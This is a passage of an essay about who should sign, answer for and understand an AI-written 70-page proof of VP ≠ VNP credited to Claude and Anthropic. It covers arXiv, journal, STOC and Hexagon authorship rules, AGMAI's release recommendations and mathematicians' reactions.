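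The two machine checks are much better evidence on whether VP equals VNP than a mathematician's name on the paper would have been. If the purpose of accountability is to keep false theorems out of the literature, the checks are a strong reply to COPE.

Checking the proof in Lean doesn't settle everything an author answers for. Someone still has to look for uncredited ideas, answer letters, rewrite confusing paragraphs and confirm that the formal statement is the right one. But the most laborious part of vouching for the VP ≠ VNP paper was finished, so a person who signed it would have had less to do than the author of an unformalized proof, which makes it harder to understand why nobody signed.

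### Anthropic as guarantor

One solution is to let someone other than the author be the guarantor. Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed something close to this for medicine in *When authorship fails* (1997). They wanted journals to replace the author list with a list of contributors and what each had done, and to name some of them as guarantors for the whole project. Some medical journals now ask for a guarantor alongside the authors.

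Under this model, the byline would name Claude for the contribution and a separate line would name Anthropic as guarantor. This rejects COPE's first premise but keeps the reason behind it, since readers could still hold somebody responsible. Rennie and colleagues proposed a stricter role for guarantors, who had to have contributed substantially themselves and made an extra effort to ensure the project's integrity. A company that only agrees to deal with complaints does less, because it can do so without having checked the proof.

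Even the weaker promise would be useful. A company can be sued, can assign staff to investigate a complaint, and may outlast a mathematician's career. But it can also lose interest once the publicity has passed. The safest arrangement would be for Anthropic to name someone on its staff who has at least compared the formal statement with the paper, and to commit to finding a replacement if that person leaves.

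People have already accepted responsibility for AI-written proofs. OpenAI's staff did so for the ten Astra results, and Huanyi Zhou and Jizhou Guo did so for their own AI-written papers. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, reports a case of more limited responsibility, in which the outside "shepherds" of an OpenAI proof in quantum physics released its Lean code with a validation and an assessment. They are answerable for what they wrote about the proof, but not necessarily for the proof itself.

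Anthropic has partly taken responsibility for the proof by putting its name in the byline, supplying a formal proof that anyone can run, and disclosing that no mathematician had checked the argument. A company trying to avoid all responsibility would be unlikely to volunteer that last fact. Most people will probably blame Anthropic anyway if something turns out to be wrong.

But a guarantor has to accept the role, and no published account of the release reports that Anthropic did. Its decision not to maintain the repository suggests that it did not. A warning that nobody has checked something is honest, but it leaves the reader with all the risk, some of which a guarantor would take on. Declining outside contributions matters less, since a company can do that and still correct its own mistakes.

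Anthropic could accept responsibility for the paper in the README without changing the byline. It would need to state this clearly, give an address for questions and promise to publish corrections. A staff or outside mathematician could compare the Lean statement with the printed theorem and sign the findings.

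## What journals, conferences and preprint servers allow

Anthropic did not need permission to put the VP ≠ VNP paper on GitHub. Most mathematicians post a paper to a preprint server first and then submit it to a journal or, in computer science, a conference. Moderators and editors decide what these venues accept, and many of the venues adopted rules against AI authors in 2023. Those rules would exclude the paper with Claude as its sole author, although the same 70 pages might be accepted under a different name.

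### arXiv and ECCC

Since the 1990s, mathematicians and physicists have posted most of their preprints on arXiv. Volunteer moderators look over submissions, but nobody referees them. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, arXiv adopted a policy on AI text generators. Under the policy, authors had to report any significant use of these tools, everyone who signed a paper was responsible for all of its contents, and the tools "should not be listed as an author".

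The policy still appears to be in force. Boboris (2026) links to a policy of the same name in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of new submission limits on 1 October, and writes that authors may "employ AI as a tool in support of their research". The VP ≠ VNP paper has no human author whose research Claude could have been supporting, so it would break the rule as it stands.

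Anthropic could solve this by removing "Claude" from the byline and leaving only its own name. In March 2023 OpenAI posted its GPT-4 technical report to arXiv with the company as the only listed author, so OpenAI's proof of VP ≠ VNP, which also has a corporate byline, would probably be acceptable. This is odd, because Anthropic's current byline, which includes Claude, is more transparent than OpenAI's about where the proof came from.

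arXiv also lists Zeilberger's computer, Shalosh B. Ekhad, as a coauthor of many papers. Ekhad isn't a language model, so the 2023 rule doesn't cover it. It would be hard to justify treating Ekhad and Claude differently on grounds of contribution, since Claude did more of the work on its paper than Ekhad usually does. Accountability is a better reason, because Zeilberger answers for whatever Ekhad publishes.

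The specialist archive ECCC would be an obvious place to post a paper on circuit complexity. Its scientific board screens submissions before posting them. ECCC posted the spanning-tree preprint by Khanna, Putterman and Song, so it accepts AI-generated mathematics, at least when people have checked it and put their names on it. It's unclear whether the board would accept a paper with no human author.

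### Two papers a month

Even with an acceptable byline, somebody would have to submit the paper to arXiv, which since 1 October has limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, adds that nobody may have more than three active submissions at once, and that rejected ones count toward the total.

Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors with advanced AI tools. Monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five submissions. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 028* that submissions in the AI category grew about sixfold in two years.

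ArXiv's limit of two submissions per person per month hasn't reversed the growth in submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the rule. If arXiv made no exceptions, at least 21,076 people submitted something that month. Much of the growth may therefore come from many people each submitting a little more, which the limit doesn't prevent.

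Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers, so moderators only had to deal with the few who far exceeded it. The new rule replaces that limit with a fixed number and assumes that a paper comes from a person with limited time. This made sense when almost every author had to think through and type their own papers, but it makes much less sense for Claude, because Anthropic can run as many copies of it as it is willing to pay for.

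The rule also counts a paper only against the person who submits it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around this by having different co-authors submit. A mathematician working alone can post two papers a month, while a group of ten could post 20.

An AI company could do the same with its staff. If each of OpenAI's 377 October results were a separate paper, one employee would need almost 16 years to submit them all, but 95 employees could do it in two months, even if none of them had worked on the mathematics. So the limit works reasonably well against one person who floods the server with AI-written papers, but it would barely slow down a large company.

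Avasthi objects that the rule ties the pace of science to the time volunteer moderators can spare. In Avasthi's view, AI-assisted research is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. For example, Claude organised Avasthi's own post from a list of grievances, and Avasthi then argued with Claude, revised the draft and signed it. This description fits the VP ≠ VNP paper less well, because no person is known to have chosen its question or judged its results.

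### Journals

Publishers settled on rules about AI authors in early 2023, mostly for the reason COPE gave, that an AI system can't take responsibility for a paper. Several adopted stricter rules than arXiv's.

| Journal or publisher | Rule | Date of this version |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | No language model "will be accepted as a credited author" | January 2023 |
| *Science* | AI tools can't be authors, and papers can't cite sources that AI tools wrote | November 2023 |
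| Elsevier | AI tools can't be authors, and papers can't cite them as authors | 2023 |
| ACM | AI tools can't be authors, and every author must be an identifiable human being | 2023 |

All four policies would rule out listing Claude as an author, but these versions are more than two years older than Claude's proof, and publishers may have changed the wording since. The ACM's is the best confirmed, because the blog Silicon Reckoner quoted its requirement of a human author in 2026.

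The rules on citations also affect later papers that rely on the proof. They were presumably meant to stop researchers from citing a chatbot's answer as if it were a publication, which is sensible because nobody else can look up a private chat. But anyone can look up a 70-page paper with a permanent address, and later work on circuits will need to cite it. Huanyi Zhou's paper on tensors lists "Claude (Anthropic)" in its bibliography, and Zhou would have to change that entry before an Elsevier journal could print the paper. An author could avoid this problem by citing OpenAI's paper for the theorem instead, because OpenAI left its model out of the byline. The credit would then go to the company that published second, with a slightly weaker bound.

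Elsevier also publishes the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory*, which accepted a paper with Ekhad as its sole author in 1990. The editors evidently saw little harm in this, though a reader could check that proof in a few minutes.

Even a journal with no rule on AI would need somebody to sign a publishing agreement. The American Mathematical Society and SIAM, the main society for applied mathematicians, both use written ones. Claude can't enter into a contract, so Anthropic would have to sign, much as an heir would for a dead author. Referees also nearly always ask for changes. Claude could draft the replies and revise the text, but an editor would want a person to contact if the discussion went badly.

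The *Annals of Mathematics*, which many mathematicians consider the field's leading journal, has published a proof that people couldn't fully check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, that relied on a huge amount of computation. Twelve referees worked on it for years and were 99% certain it was right, and the *Annals* published it in 2005. Hales then led a project to formalize the whole proof, which took until 2014.

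The journal's editors also said in a statement that they will consider a computer-assisted proof if the theorem is exceptionally important. Referees check the human part in the usual way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they look at how the authors guarded against errors.

Claude's paper would do very well on the second test, since two independent programs have checked its Lean proof, a stage that took Hales another decade to reach. The first test is harder to apply, because the paper has no human part. Referees could read the 70 pages like any other manuscript, and the machine checks would let them concentrate on whether the text is clear and credits earlier work. But the statement is about correctness, so an editor can't use it to decide the byline. Press accounts of the release don't mention a submission to any journal or a response from one.

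Replacing Claude's name with an employee's would satisfy the rule against AI authors, but it would break the ACM's rule against gift authorship if the employee had only improved the presentation. The safest way to get the proof into a journal is for a mathematician to study it and write a new account. That paper would have a human author who understood the proof, though acknowledging the source would be awkward in a journal with *Science*'s rule on citations.

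### Rules about ideas

Someone who did none of the work can easily satisfy a requirement for a human name, as customers of the paper mill that Dolores-Cuenca imagines would. Dolores-Cuenca cites a study that attributes at least 2% of submissions across the sciences to existing paper mills.

Some newer policies concern where a paper's ideas came from. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from 2026, one from the publisher Springer Nature and one from the machine-learning conference ICLR. If a rule covered only wording, an Anthropic researcher could rewrite Claude's paper sentence by sentence and sign the result. A rule about ideas would not allow this, because the two-case argument and the diagonalization would still be Claude's. Where AI authors are also banned, nobody could sign the paper as original research.

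An editor would also need a way to find out whose ideas a paper contains. In August 2026 an AI detector flagged a *Wall Street Journal* article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated, and Druckenmiller readily admitted to using AI. Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, replied that what matters is whether an article reflects "an author's original argument". As Rajendhran and colleagues point out, Gigot gave no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs. The VP ≠ VNP transcripts would be evidence of this kind, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

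Rajendhran and colleagues tried to detect the source of the ideas from the text alone. Their program, IDEALENS, reduces a document to an outline of what each part does and classifies the outline, so that the wording matters as little as possible. They had AI models write texts from increasingly detailed human plans. IDEALENS flagged 95% of the texts as AI when the plans were sparse and 7% when they were detailed. Pangram 4, a detector based on wording, still flagged 92% of the texts written from detailed plans. They also collected 50 stories that people had written from AI-generated plans. IDEALENS flagged 68% of these and Pangram 8%.

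These results show that the origin of ideas can leave traces in a text even after a person has rewritten it. But the program missed about a third of the stories, and it was trained on a million ordinary web documents, which are very different from proofs. Proofs also vary less than stories, because the theorem and the available tools largely determine the outline, so two people who prove the same lemma may well do it in the same order. A journal that wants to know who thought of a proof will probably have to ask the author and rely on their honesty.

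### STOC 2027

Theoretical computer scientists often publish at conferences. One of the most important is STOC, the ACM's annual symposium on the theory of computing, where Valiant presented the VP versus VNP question in 1979, so it would be a fitting place to publish the proof.

The programme committee introduced experimental rules for the 2027 edition because it thinks AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but submissions are public and carry the authors' names, nobody may be an author of more than five, and each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work.

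The ACM publishes STOC's proceedings and accepts only human authors, so Claude's paper would be ineligible regardless of the new rules, even though "Claude" might seem to meet the requirement for names. The new rules are still worth applying to the paper because they cover more than whether the author is human.

STOC's limit of five papers per author only works if each name belongs to one person. Researchers all over the world use Claude, and if STOC let it be an author, five of them could each list it on a paper and Anthropic could not submit its own paper under Claude's name. Anthropic could reply that its internal research model is a different author from the Claude everyone else uses, which is probably true. But it could then claim five more papers for each new version, and the limit would no longer serve its purpose.

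The difficulty with the video is who would appear in it, since the committee is worried about whether any person understands the work. Claude could write a good script, and other software could turn it into a talk with a synthetic voice. That might be a helpful introduction to the proof, but it wouldn't be evidence that a person understands it. An Anthropic researcher could record the video instead. If they could explain the two cases and why the bound has the form it does, the committee would have its evidence, but the researcher wouldn't be one of the paper's authors.

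Under STOC's rules, an author must be able to explain a paper's ideas but doesn't need to have come up with them. A video isn't a very strict test of this, since someone could read out a script they don't understand, though it would be embarrassing to do that in public, under their own name, on a famous problem. Khanna, Putterman and Song could easily make a video explaining their spanning-tree algorithm, because they verified and simplified the argument themselves.

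### Hexagon

The paper is on GitHub and on Hexagon, a repository for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where it is number 2611.00954. The site's metadata names the Hexagon Mathematics Foundation. Hexagon uses the same subject codes as arXiv, such as math.CO for combinatorics and cs.CC for computational complexity, and numbers papers the same way, with 2611 standing for November 2026.

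Hexagon was still in its test phase in November. According to its home page, Hexagon screens every deposit automatically, and during this phase a human moderator also reviews each one. It doesn't carry out peer review, and acceptance is "not a judgment of correctness, quality, or novelty". A work posted on 10 November was numbered 2611.00260. If the numbers follow the order of arrival, almost 700 more deposits came in before Claude's paper. arXiv received about that many every half day in October, so a human moderator can still keep up with Hexagon's deposits.

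Hexagon is most unusual in how it describes who is behind a work. Its listings give the names after the words "Contributed by". Two labels after the abstract show whether the text is mainly by a human or an AI, and how much of the work a human understands.

| Work | Contributed by | Text | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pages on projections in three-dimensional space | zoushanzhong zou | Primarily human-written | All parts |
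| 42 pages on Fourier and Hadamard matrices | Teo Banica | Primarily AI-generated | Some parts |
| 37 pages on inequalities for holographic entropy | Antti Hippeläinen | Primarily AI-generated | No parts |

The last two rows come from Hexagon's *Quantum Physics* listing. In the third row, a person has put their name on 37 pages of mathematics and disclosed that no human understands any of it. On arXiv, signing the same paper would make that person responsible for all of its contents. "Contributed by" is weaker than "by". It can mean that someone did part of the work, or only that they submitted the finished work to the repository. This vagueness lets people share a result without pretending to have thought of it or to understand it, but readers don't learn how much the contributor did.

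These labels suit the VP ≠ VNP paper much better than a traditional author line. "Primarily AI-generated" is the only accurate choice for the first label. For the second, "some parts" would be fair if the researchers who improved the presentation understood the introduction and perhaps more, and "no parts" would be fair if they only tidied up the prose.

It also isn't obvious whose understanding the label should describe. Lance Fortnow was soon able to describe the structure of the argument on his blog. If the label is about the contributor's understanding, Fortnow's doesn't affect it. If it's about people in general, somebody should update it as mathematicians work through the proof, and it would be useful to know when it changes to "all parts". The label would then be more informative than a byline, which stays the same however many people understand the paper.

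Neither label identifies someone who will answer for the work. A third label, with the name of a guarantor, would be a useful addition.

### GenRxiv, Palomar and ProofForum

GenRxiv, which describes itself as an archive for AI-generated research, requires human authors with an ORCID iD, a number that identifies an individual researcher. They must have reviewed the work and checked it for accuracy, but they don't need to disclose what the AI did. The site has a guide for AI agents, so Claude could prepare a manuscript for submission but couldn't be listed as its author.

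Hexagon and GenRxiv have nearly opposite rules. Hexagon accepts text from contributors who admit they understand none of it, but its readers learn that an AI wrote it. GenRxiv requires authors to have checked everything and lets them leave the AI unmentioned. GenRxiv's approach protects better against mistakes if authors do what they promised, while Hexagon's is better for readers who want to know where a proof came from. The VP ≠ VNP paper couldn't go on GenRxiv, even under an employee's name, until that employee had checked it.

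Palomar, which Trombetti mentions in the essay on ProofForum, is a registry of mathematics that Lean has verified. Claude's formal proof would fit well there, though the registry would suit the Lean code better than the printed paper.

ProofForum, which Trombetti developed with friends and colleagues in the late summer of 2026, is for printed proofs. Trombetti describes it as a sort of GitHub for proofs, where mathematicians can point out gaps, suggest corrections, note that a result is already known or certify that an argument seems correct. Over time, a proof could gain "collective mathematical confidence" that doesn't depend on the reputation of the person who posted it. Trombetti also hopes that a public record of what AI systems have already tried would save people from paying for the same search twice.

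Trombetti has submitted several AI-generated papers to the site. They address problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection of open questions in group theory. Trombetti hadn't checked every detail of the papers and regards this as part of the experiment. If Anthropic posted its paper there too, a mathematician who found a gap or a missing citation could report it on the site, and other readers would see the report next to the proof.

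## Understanding: how mathematicians responded

Journals and archives mostly reject AI authors because a model can't take responsibility for a paper. Mathematicians also expect authors to understand what they publish. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) put that expectation in writing on 29 September 2026, in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*. AGMAI's norm is that authors should understand the paper's mathematical argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for the content.

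The VP ≠ VNP paper, which came out eight weeks later, appears to break this norm. But AGMAI had expected AI companies to produce papers nobody understood, and had written separate advice for them.

### Who AGMAI is

AGMAI has nine members, including Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist at EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians endorsed a protest statement called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", and OpenAI's response to it prompted the group's formation. Because of this origin, some mathematicians suspected that AGMAI was working for OpenAI. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) replied that members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides their technical support.

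Hairer joined because AI companies had been releasing important results on their own websites with "abject levels of scholarship". Hairer thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain afterwards. Jerome Buzzi objected in a comment that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had cared about academic standards. Anthropic's conduct partly supports Buzzi. Two of its own mathematicians studied and validated Claude's zeta-function paper in August, so the company knew how to get a human reading before a release.

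AGMAI also asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, and more than 600 replied. The survey was about a case in which OpenAI had announced, without giving details, that it had many results. AGMAI reports that "a clear plurality", which may be less than a majority, supported its recommendations, and people who answer such surveys probably have stronger opinions than most. The replies are still better evidence of what mathematicians think than the views of nine advisers, who, as Hairer admits, aren't a representative sample.

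AGMAI's recommendations depend on whether anyone understands the result. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and is responsible for it, AGMAI wants that person to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If the people who prompted the AI don't understand its output, AGMAI wants the company to release it with a detailed record of how the AI produced it, and then pay for much of the work of understanding it. In its README, Anthropic places the VP ≠ VNP paper under the advice for results that nobody yet understands.

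### The release, item by item

The table compares the release with what AGMAI asks of a company in that position. "Unknown" means the published accounts don't settle the matter.

| What AGMAI asks for | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Unmet | The model is internal and unreleased |
| Citation of earlier papers with related ideas | Unknown | No account describes a literature search; nobody has reported a missing credit |
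| A readable paper in the usual style | Met | Anthropic's researchers improved the presentation; Lance Fortnow outlined the argument within a day |
| Prompt deposit in an independent repository | Met | Hexagon has the paper, under a November number |
| Name of the model | Partly met | Faisal reports only "an internal research model of Claude" |
| Prompts | Unknown | No account mentions any |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | Unknown | No account mentions one |
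| Time taken and estimated cost | Unmet | According to Antipov, Anthropic disclosed neither the running time nor the computing power |
| Formalization to community standards | Partly met | The Lean proof passes two checkers; accounts don't mention the extra files AGMAI wants |
| How AI came to be used on this problem | Unknown | No account reports who chose it or why |
| Number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Unknown | AGMAI asks for this only when a company releases many results at once |
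| Support for human understanding, including money | Unknown | No account mentions an offer |

Anthropic did best on the paper itself and worst on explaining how it was produced. The company could still fill most of the gaps in an afternoon, because it presumably has records of the prompts, the running time and the cost.

AGMAI wants companies to search the literature and cite the first appearance of an idea even if the model found it independently, because AI systems often rediscover things. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. VP ≠ VNP was a much more famous problem, so an overlooked proof of the whole conjecture is very unlikely, but it is quite possible that one of the lemmas has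 an overlooked source. A specialist in algebraic complexity would be the best person to look for it.

The formalization standards include a "challenge file" for a program called comparator, which states the theorem in Lean without its proof. Comparator confirms that the long proof establishes exactly that theorem, and a mathematician can then compare the short file with the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recommends several tests before anyone trusts AI-generated Lean code, and says that in many cases nobody had systematically run them on the 722 papers OpenAI released in October. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from that release, or 13%, didn't state the theorem in the corresponding paper. Nobody has found such a mismatch in Anthropic's files, but a challenge file would make it easier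 to rule one out.

A company can get around the request about failures by publishing one result at a time, because it then never has to count the problems its model couldn't solve. Readers need that number as much as the results to judge how capable the model is. Anthropic released its results this way, with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October and the Riemann and VP ≠ VNP proofs three days apart in November.

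AGMAI also asks companies not to use mathematical results as marketing. This is harder to assess because it depends on motives. Novaknown points out that the Riemann proof came out the day after Anthropic's IPO, its first public sale of shares. The VP ≠ VNP paper therefore followed within the same week. The timing looks like good publicity for a newly listed company, but OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours after Anthropic's, and a race between the two companies would explain the date just as well.

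AGMAI recommends that companies release significant results as soon as possible and then make sure that people come to understand them. It doesn't ask companies to wait for a mathematician to study a proof first. Anthropic therefore didn't break the recommendations by publishing the 70-page proof unchecked, though it would if it did nothing afterwards to help people understand it.

OpenAI has done more here. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) describes how the company handed its three late-October results to expert "shepherds" for completion. This doesn't quite match AGMAI's recommendations, because OpenAI recruited at least one of the shepherds itself. AGMAI wants the mathematical community to direct the work and existing nonprofit institutions to decide who gets the money. Anthropic could meet that request by giving one of those institutions a grant, without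 choosing any mathematicians itself.

### Reactions after 23 November

Experts praised the theorem within days. Fortnow ranked it as the year's most important result in complexity so far. *New Scientist* also spoke to Tom Gur at Cambridge and Varun Kanade at Oxford. According to 张's account of their comments, Gur said the advance went far beyond what mathematicians' earlier techniques could do and called it a powerful tool for studying how hard problems are, though it isn't yet clear how widely it applies. Kanade, by the same account, stressed that P versus NP will need new methods. *Quanta Magazine* was less enthusiastic, and said the finding was of interest "mostly to complexity theorists" for now.

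张 also relays a comment about AI in general by Ben Livshits of Imperial College London. Livshits thinks AI can now do research-level mathematics and theoretical computer science, and that its long-term effects on science deserve careful thought.

Complaints about how Anthropic released this paper are hard to find. The closest is from Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, but it concerns Anthropic's publicity for a different result and has no bearing on who should sign a proof. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic could factor large numbers quickly and so break the encryption that protects the internet. On the Monday the company announced a much less alarming attack on a little-used encryption method. The attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. Recht told Quanta Magazine that Anthropic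 had "irresponsibly let a rumor mill run amok".

Aaronson was more annoyed with the critics. He expected people to declare the proofs wrong over unused Lean code or small differences between the Lean version and the text. He would be happy to hear from experts about real technical problems. Some small differences matter to a mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the printed paper, so it would be a pity if anyone didn't report one for fear of looking like a denier.

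No mathematician's view of the byline has surfaced. Fortnow and Aaronson wrote about the theorem. The early comments under Aaronson's post are about a technical barrier in complexity theory, a website where people contribute money and AI agents to a search for a proof of P ≠ NP, and how much money and energy AI uses. Mathematicians may have discussed the byline privately or on social media. Their public silence could mean that they accept it, but they also had the proof of a 47-year-old conjecture to think about, and an AI byline was no longer new because Claude had already signed the October paper on 3-SAT.

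### Who has read the proof

On 25 November Naru News reported that no human mathematician had checked the proof, and nobody appears to have announced since then that they have read it in full. Twelve days is a short time to check 70 pages of new mathematics. Novaknown found no human confirmation of either company's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month after the refutations came out.

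Several people have read enough of the proof to explain parts of it. In a post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow outlined the argument and assessed how far its method might go. We can test whether an arithmetic circuit computes anything other than zero by putting in random numbers, because a nonzero polynomial rarely gives zero at a random point. The corresponding question for even a very simple circuit of ANDs and ORs is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Arithmetic circuits may therefore be much weaker than the circuits in an ordinary computer, and a technique for proving limits on them may not work on the stronger kind. Fortnow couldn't say what the proof means for the future of Geometric Complexity Theory, the programme that had aimed at the same theorem.

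Aaronson prefaced his own sketch with "From what little I understand so far". He was interested in how the proof gets past the known barriers, which are theorems showing that certain kinds of argument can't settle questions like P versus NP. He thinks diagonalization should let it avoid the natural proofs barrier. For another barrier, relativization, he said there is "probably also a story to tell", but he didn't yet know how to tell it. The first commenter, Vitor, asked whether that barrier exists for arithmetic circuits.

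An author would normally answer such questions at a seminar, and AGMAI mentions seminars and conference talks among the ways mathematicians come to understand new work. Here Aaronson and Vitor have to work out the answers themselves or ask an AI model that didn't write the paper. The questions are also a good test of whether somebody understands the proof, since a person could follow every line and still not know why the proof avoids a barrier.

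Explanations for beginners appeared too. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works through the 3-by-3 matrix with the numbers 1 to 9, whose determinant is 0 and whose permanent is 450. The post ends by claiming that if P equals NP, there must be some trick for computing permanents with logical operations on bits, but nobody knows whether that's true. The permanent counts solutions, and a fast way to find one solution might not give a fast way to count them all exactly. The mistake is easy to make, and the paper's byline lists no human expert a blogger could have sent a draft to.

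Other researchers have proved related results, though it isn't clear that any of these extends Claude's argument. Huanyi Zhou's paper on tensors cites Anthropic's paper and reaches the conjecture by a different method. In the GitHub project *bss-permanent-separations*, samueleverett01 uses the permanent to separate classes of problems for an idealised computer that handles real numbers exactly. The project's description doesn't mention Anthropic's paper and says that AI wrote most of the work.

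#### From eight pages to five

A proof by OpenAI's model shows how quickly people can absorb an AI result when it is short. It rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that had troubled number theorists for decades. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) recounts what happened to it:

| Version | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 8 pages |
| Bill Banks's detailed explanation | 19 pages |
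| Bryce Kerr's proof, with an older theorem of Masser's | 6 pages |
| Ben Green's proof | 5 pages |

Banks made the argument longer so that people could follow it, and Kerr and Green then found ways to shorten it. By early November number theorists had a proof that an expert could read in a few hours. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London asked why mathematicians had missed the proof for decades if five pages were enough. Mathematicians could ask this only once they understood the proof, and a good answer might help them with other problems.

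By contrast, Novaknown writes that "nobody can explain why" the Riemann hypothesis is true, even though six checking programs have accepted the proof's 17.4 million lines of Lean. A mathematician reading five pages a day would take two weeks to read the VP ≠ VNP paper and 137 years to read the 250,000 written pages that Levent Alpöge mentioned.

Someone who judged only by the names on the two proofs would probably guess wrong about which one a person understands. Nobody can read the proof with a human name attached, while a specialist could finish the other in a reasonable time.

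### Why insist on human understanding?

Many mathematicians were worried about AI before either proof appeared. About 60 researchers and policymakers met at Leiden University in autumn 2025, and some of them later wrote the Leiden Declaration, an 11-page statement published in June 2026. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) lists the declaration's main demands as disclosure of AI use, peer review of every paper, and public funding and legal resources to help universities keep up with companies.

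The declaration's drafters feared that AI makes subtle mistakes that are hard to spot, but the Lean check removes most of that worry for the VP ≠ VNP theorem. They also feared secrecy, and the paper is a good example of this because Anthropic has been very open about Claude having written it but much less open about how. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at the Eindhoven University of Technology, told Sloman that with AI proofs "we retreat behind closed doors" because of commercial interest. The article's example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three hard competition problems in 2024. More than a year passed before a peer-reviewed journal published its methods.

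A more basic reason for insisting on human understanding is older than AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that they were unhappy because they wanted to understand the theorem, not because they really doubted it.

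Thurston had learned this from experience. In the 1970s he proved a string of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians had largely left the subject, even though plenty of good questions remained. Newcomers found his papers hard to get into, and people warned each other that he was cleaning the subject out. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others understand how he thought, and that field flourished. An AI model can prove theorems much faster than Thurston could, so it could also drive people out of a field faster. Claude has just proved the central conjecture of algebraic complexity, and a student choosing a thesis topic may wonder what is left to work on.

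Others, such as András Juhász, think mathematics gains from a new theorem no matter who finds it. They can hold this view and still value understanding. Mathematicians constantly use theorems whose proofs they haven't read. Probably nobody has read the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which about a hundred mathematicians wrote over several decades, yet group theorists rely on it. A true theorem that nobody fully understands is still useful, and a correct proof gives people something to study. Ben Green's five-page proof, for example, would not exist without OpenAI's eight-page proof.

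This seems right as an argument for publishing. Had Anthropic kept the paper private until one of its staff had mastered it, everyone else would have lost time, and nobody would have understood it sooner. The argument is weaker as a reply to Thurston, whose theorems were public and correct even as mathematicians left the field. Later he did more to help other people. That supports AGMAI's combination of early release and support afterwards, and it suggests that the support matters more.

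The two sides therefore disagree less about this paper than their slogans suggest, because people who care mainly about theorems can still welcome a good exposition, and those who care mainly about understanding need a proof to understand. They would disagree more if a company offered a thousand more theorems like this one and no help with reading them. The first group might gladly accept, but the second would worry that students and researchers would stop trying to prove things themselves, and that eventually too few people would be able to read the proofs.

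### A broken norm or an honest admission?

Taken literally, AGMAI's norm rules out Claude's byline, because Claude can't take full responsibility for the paper. It is harder to say whether Claude understands the argument. The model that found the proof could probably explain each step and perhaps say why the method avoids a barrier, and mathematicians judge one another's understanding by such explanations. But AGMAI is concerned with human understanding.

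No other byline would have satisfied the norm on the day of release. Naming an employee who hadn't checked the proof would also have violated it, and would have misled readers into thinking someone had. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's name on its own paper whether anyone at the company understands it. AGMAI seems to accept that such papers will exist, because none of its five steps for their initial release concerns whose name goes on them. Its norm covers when a mathematician should sign a paper, but not what byline a company should use when no mathematician can honestly sign.

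The idea that the byline is an admission has some merit, since a reader who sees only "CLAUDE · ANTHROPIC" will at least suspect that no person vouches for the argument. But the reader can't confirm this from the byline, because Anthropic also called the zeta-function paper Claude's, and two of its mathematicians had validated that one. The actual admission is the sentence in the README about the lack of a human check, which a reader who downloads only the paper could miss. Hexagon's label for human understanding would be a better place for it.

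Suppose an algebraic complexity theorist spends the winter on the 70 pages, works out how the proof gets past relativization, and posts a 20-page version. Claude would still be the only author of the original, which would still break the norm as AGMAI worded it. But the new paper would have an author who understood the argument, had verified it, and could answer for it in a seminar, which is most of what AGMAI wanted.

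## Credit: priority, careers, prizes and ownership

A theorist who wrote that 20-page version would get credit for explaining the proof, but far less than for finding it. Mathematicians rely on credit for finding proofs to decide who was first, whom to hire and who gets prizes. Claude can't take a job or spend prize money, so its credit is useful mainly to Anthropic.

### Less than four hours apart

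Anthropic and OpenAI both published on the afternoon of 23 November, San Francisco time. The times below come from 凤凰网, converted from Beijing time.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 November | OpenAI had its proof, according to its own update log |
| 23 November, 1:43 p.m. | Anthropic published 70 pages with the bound 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) |
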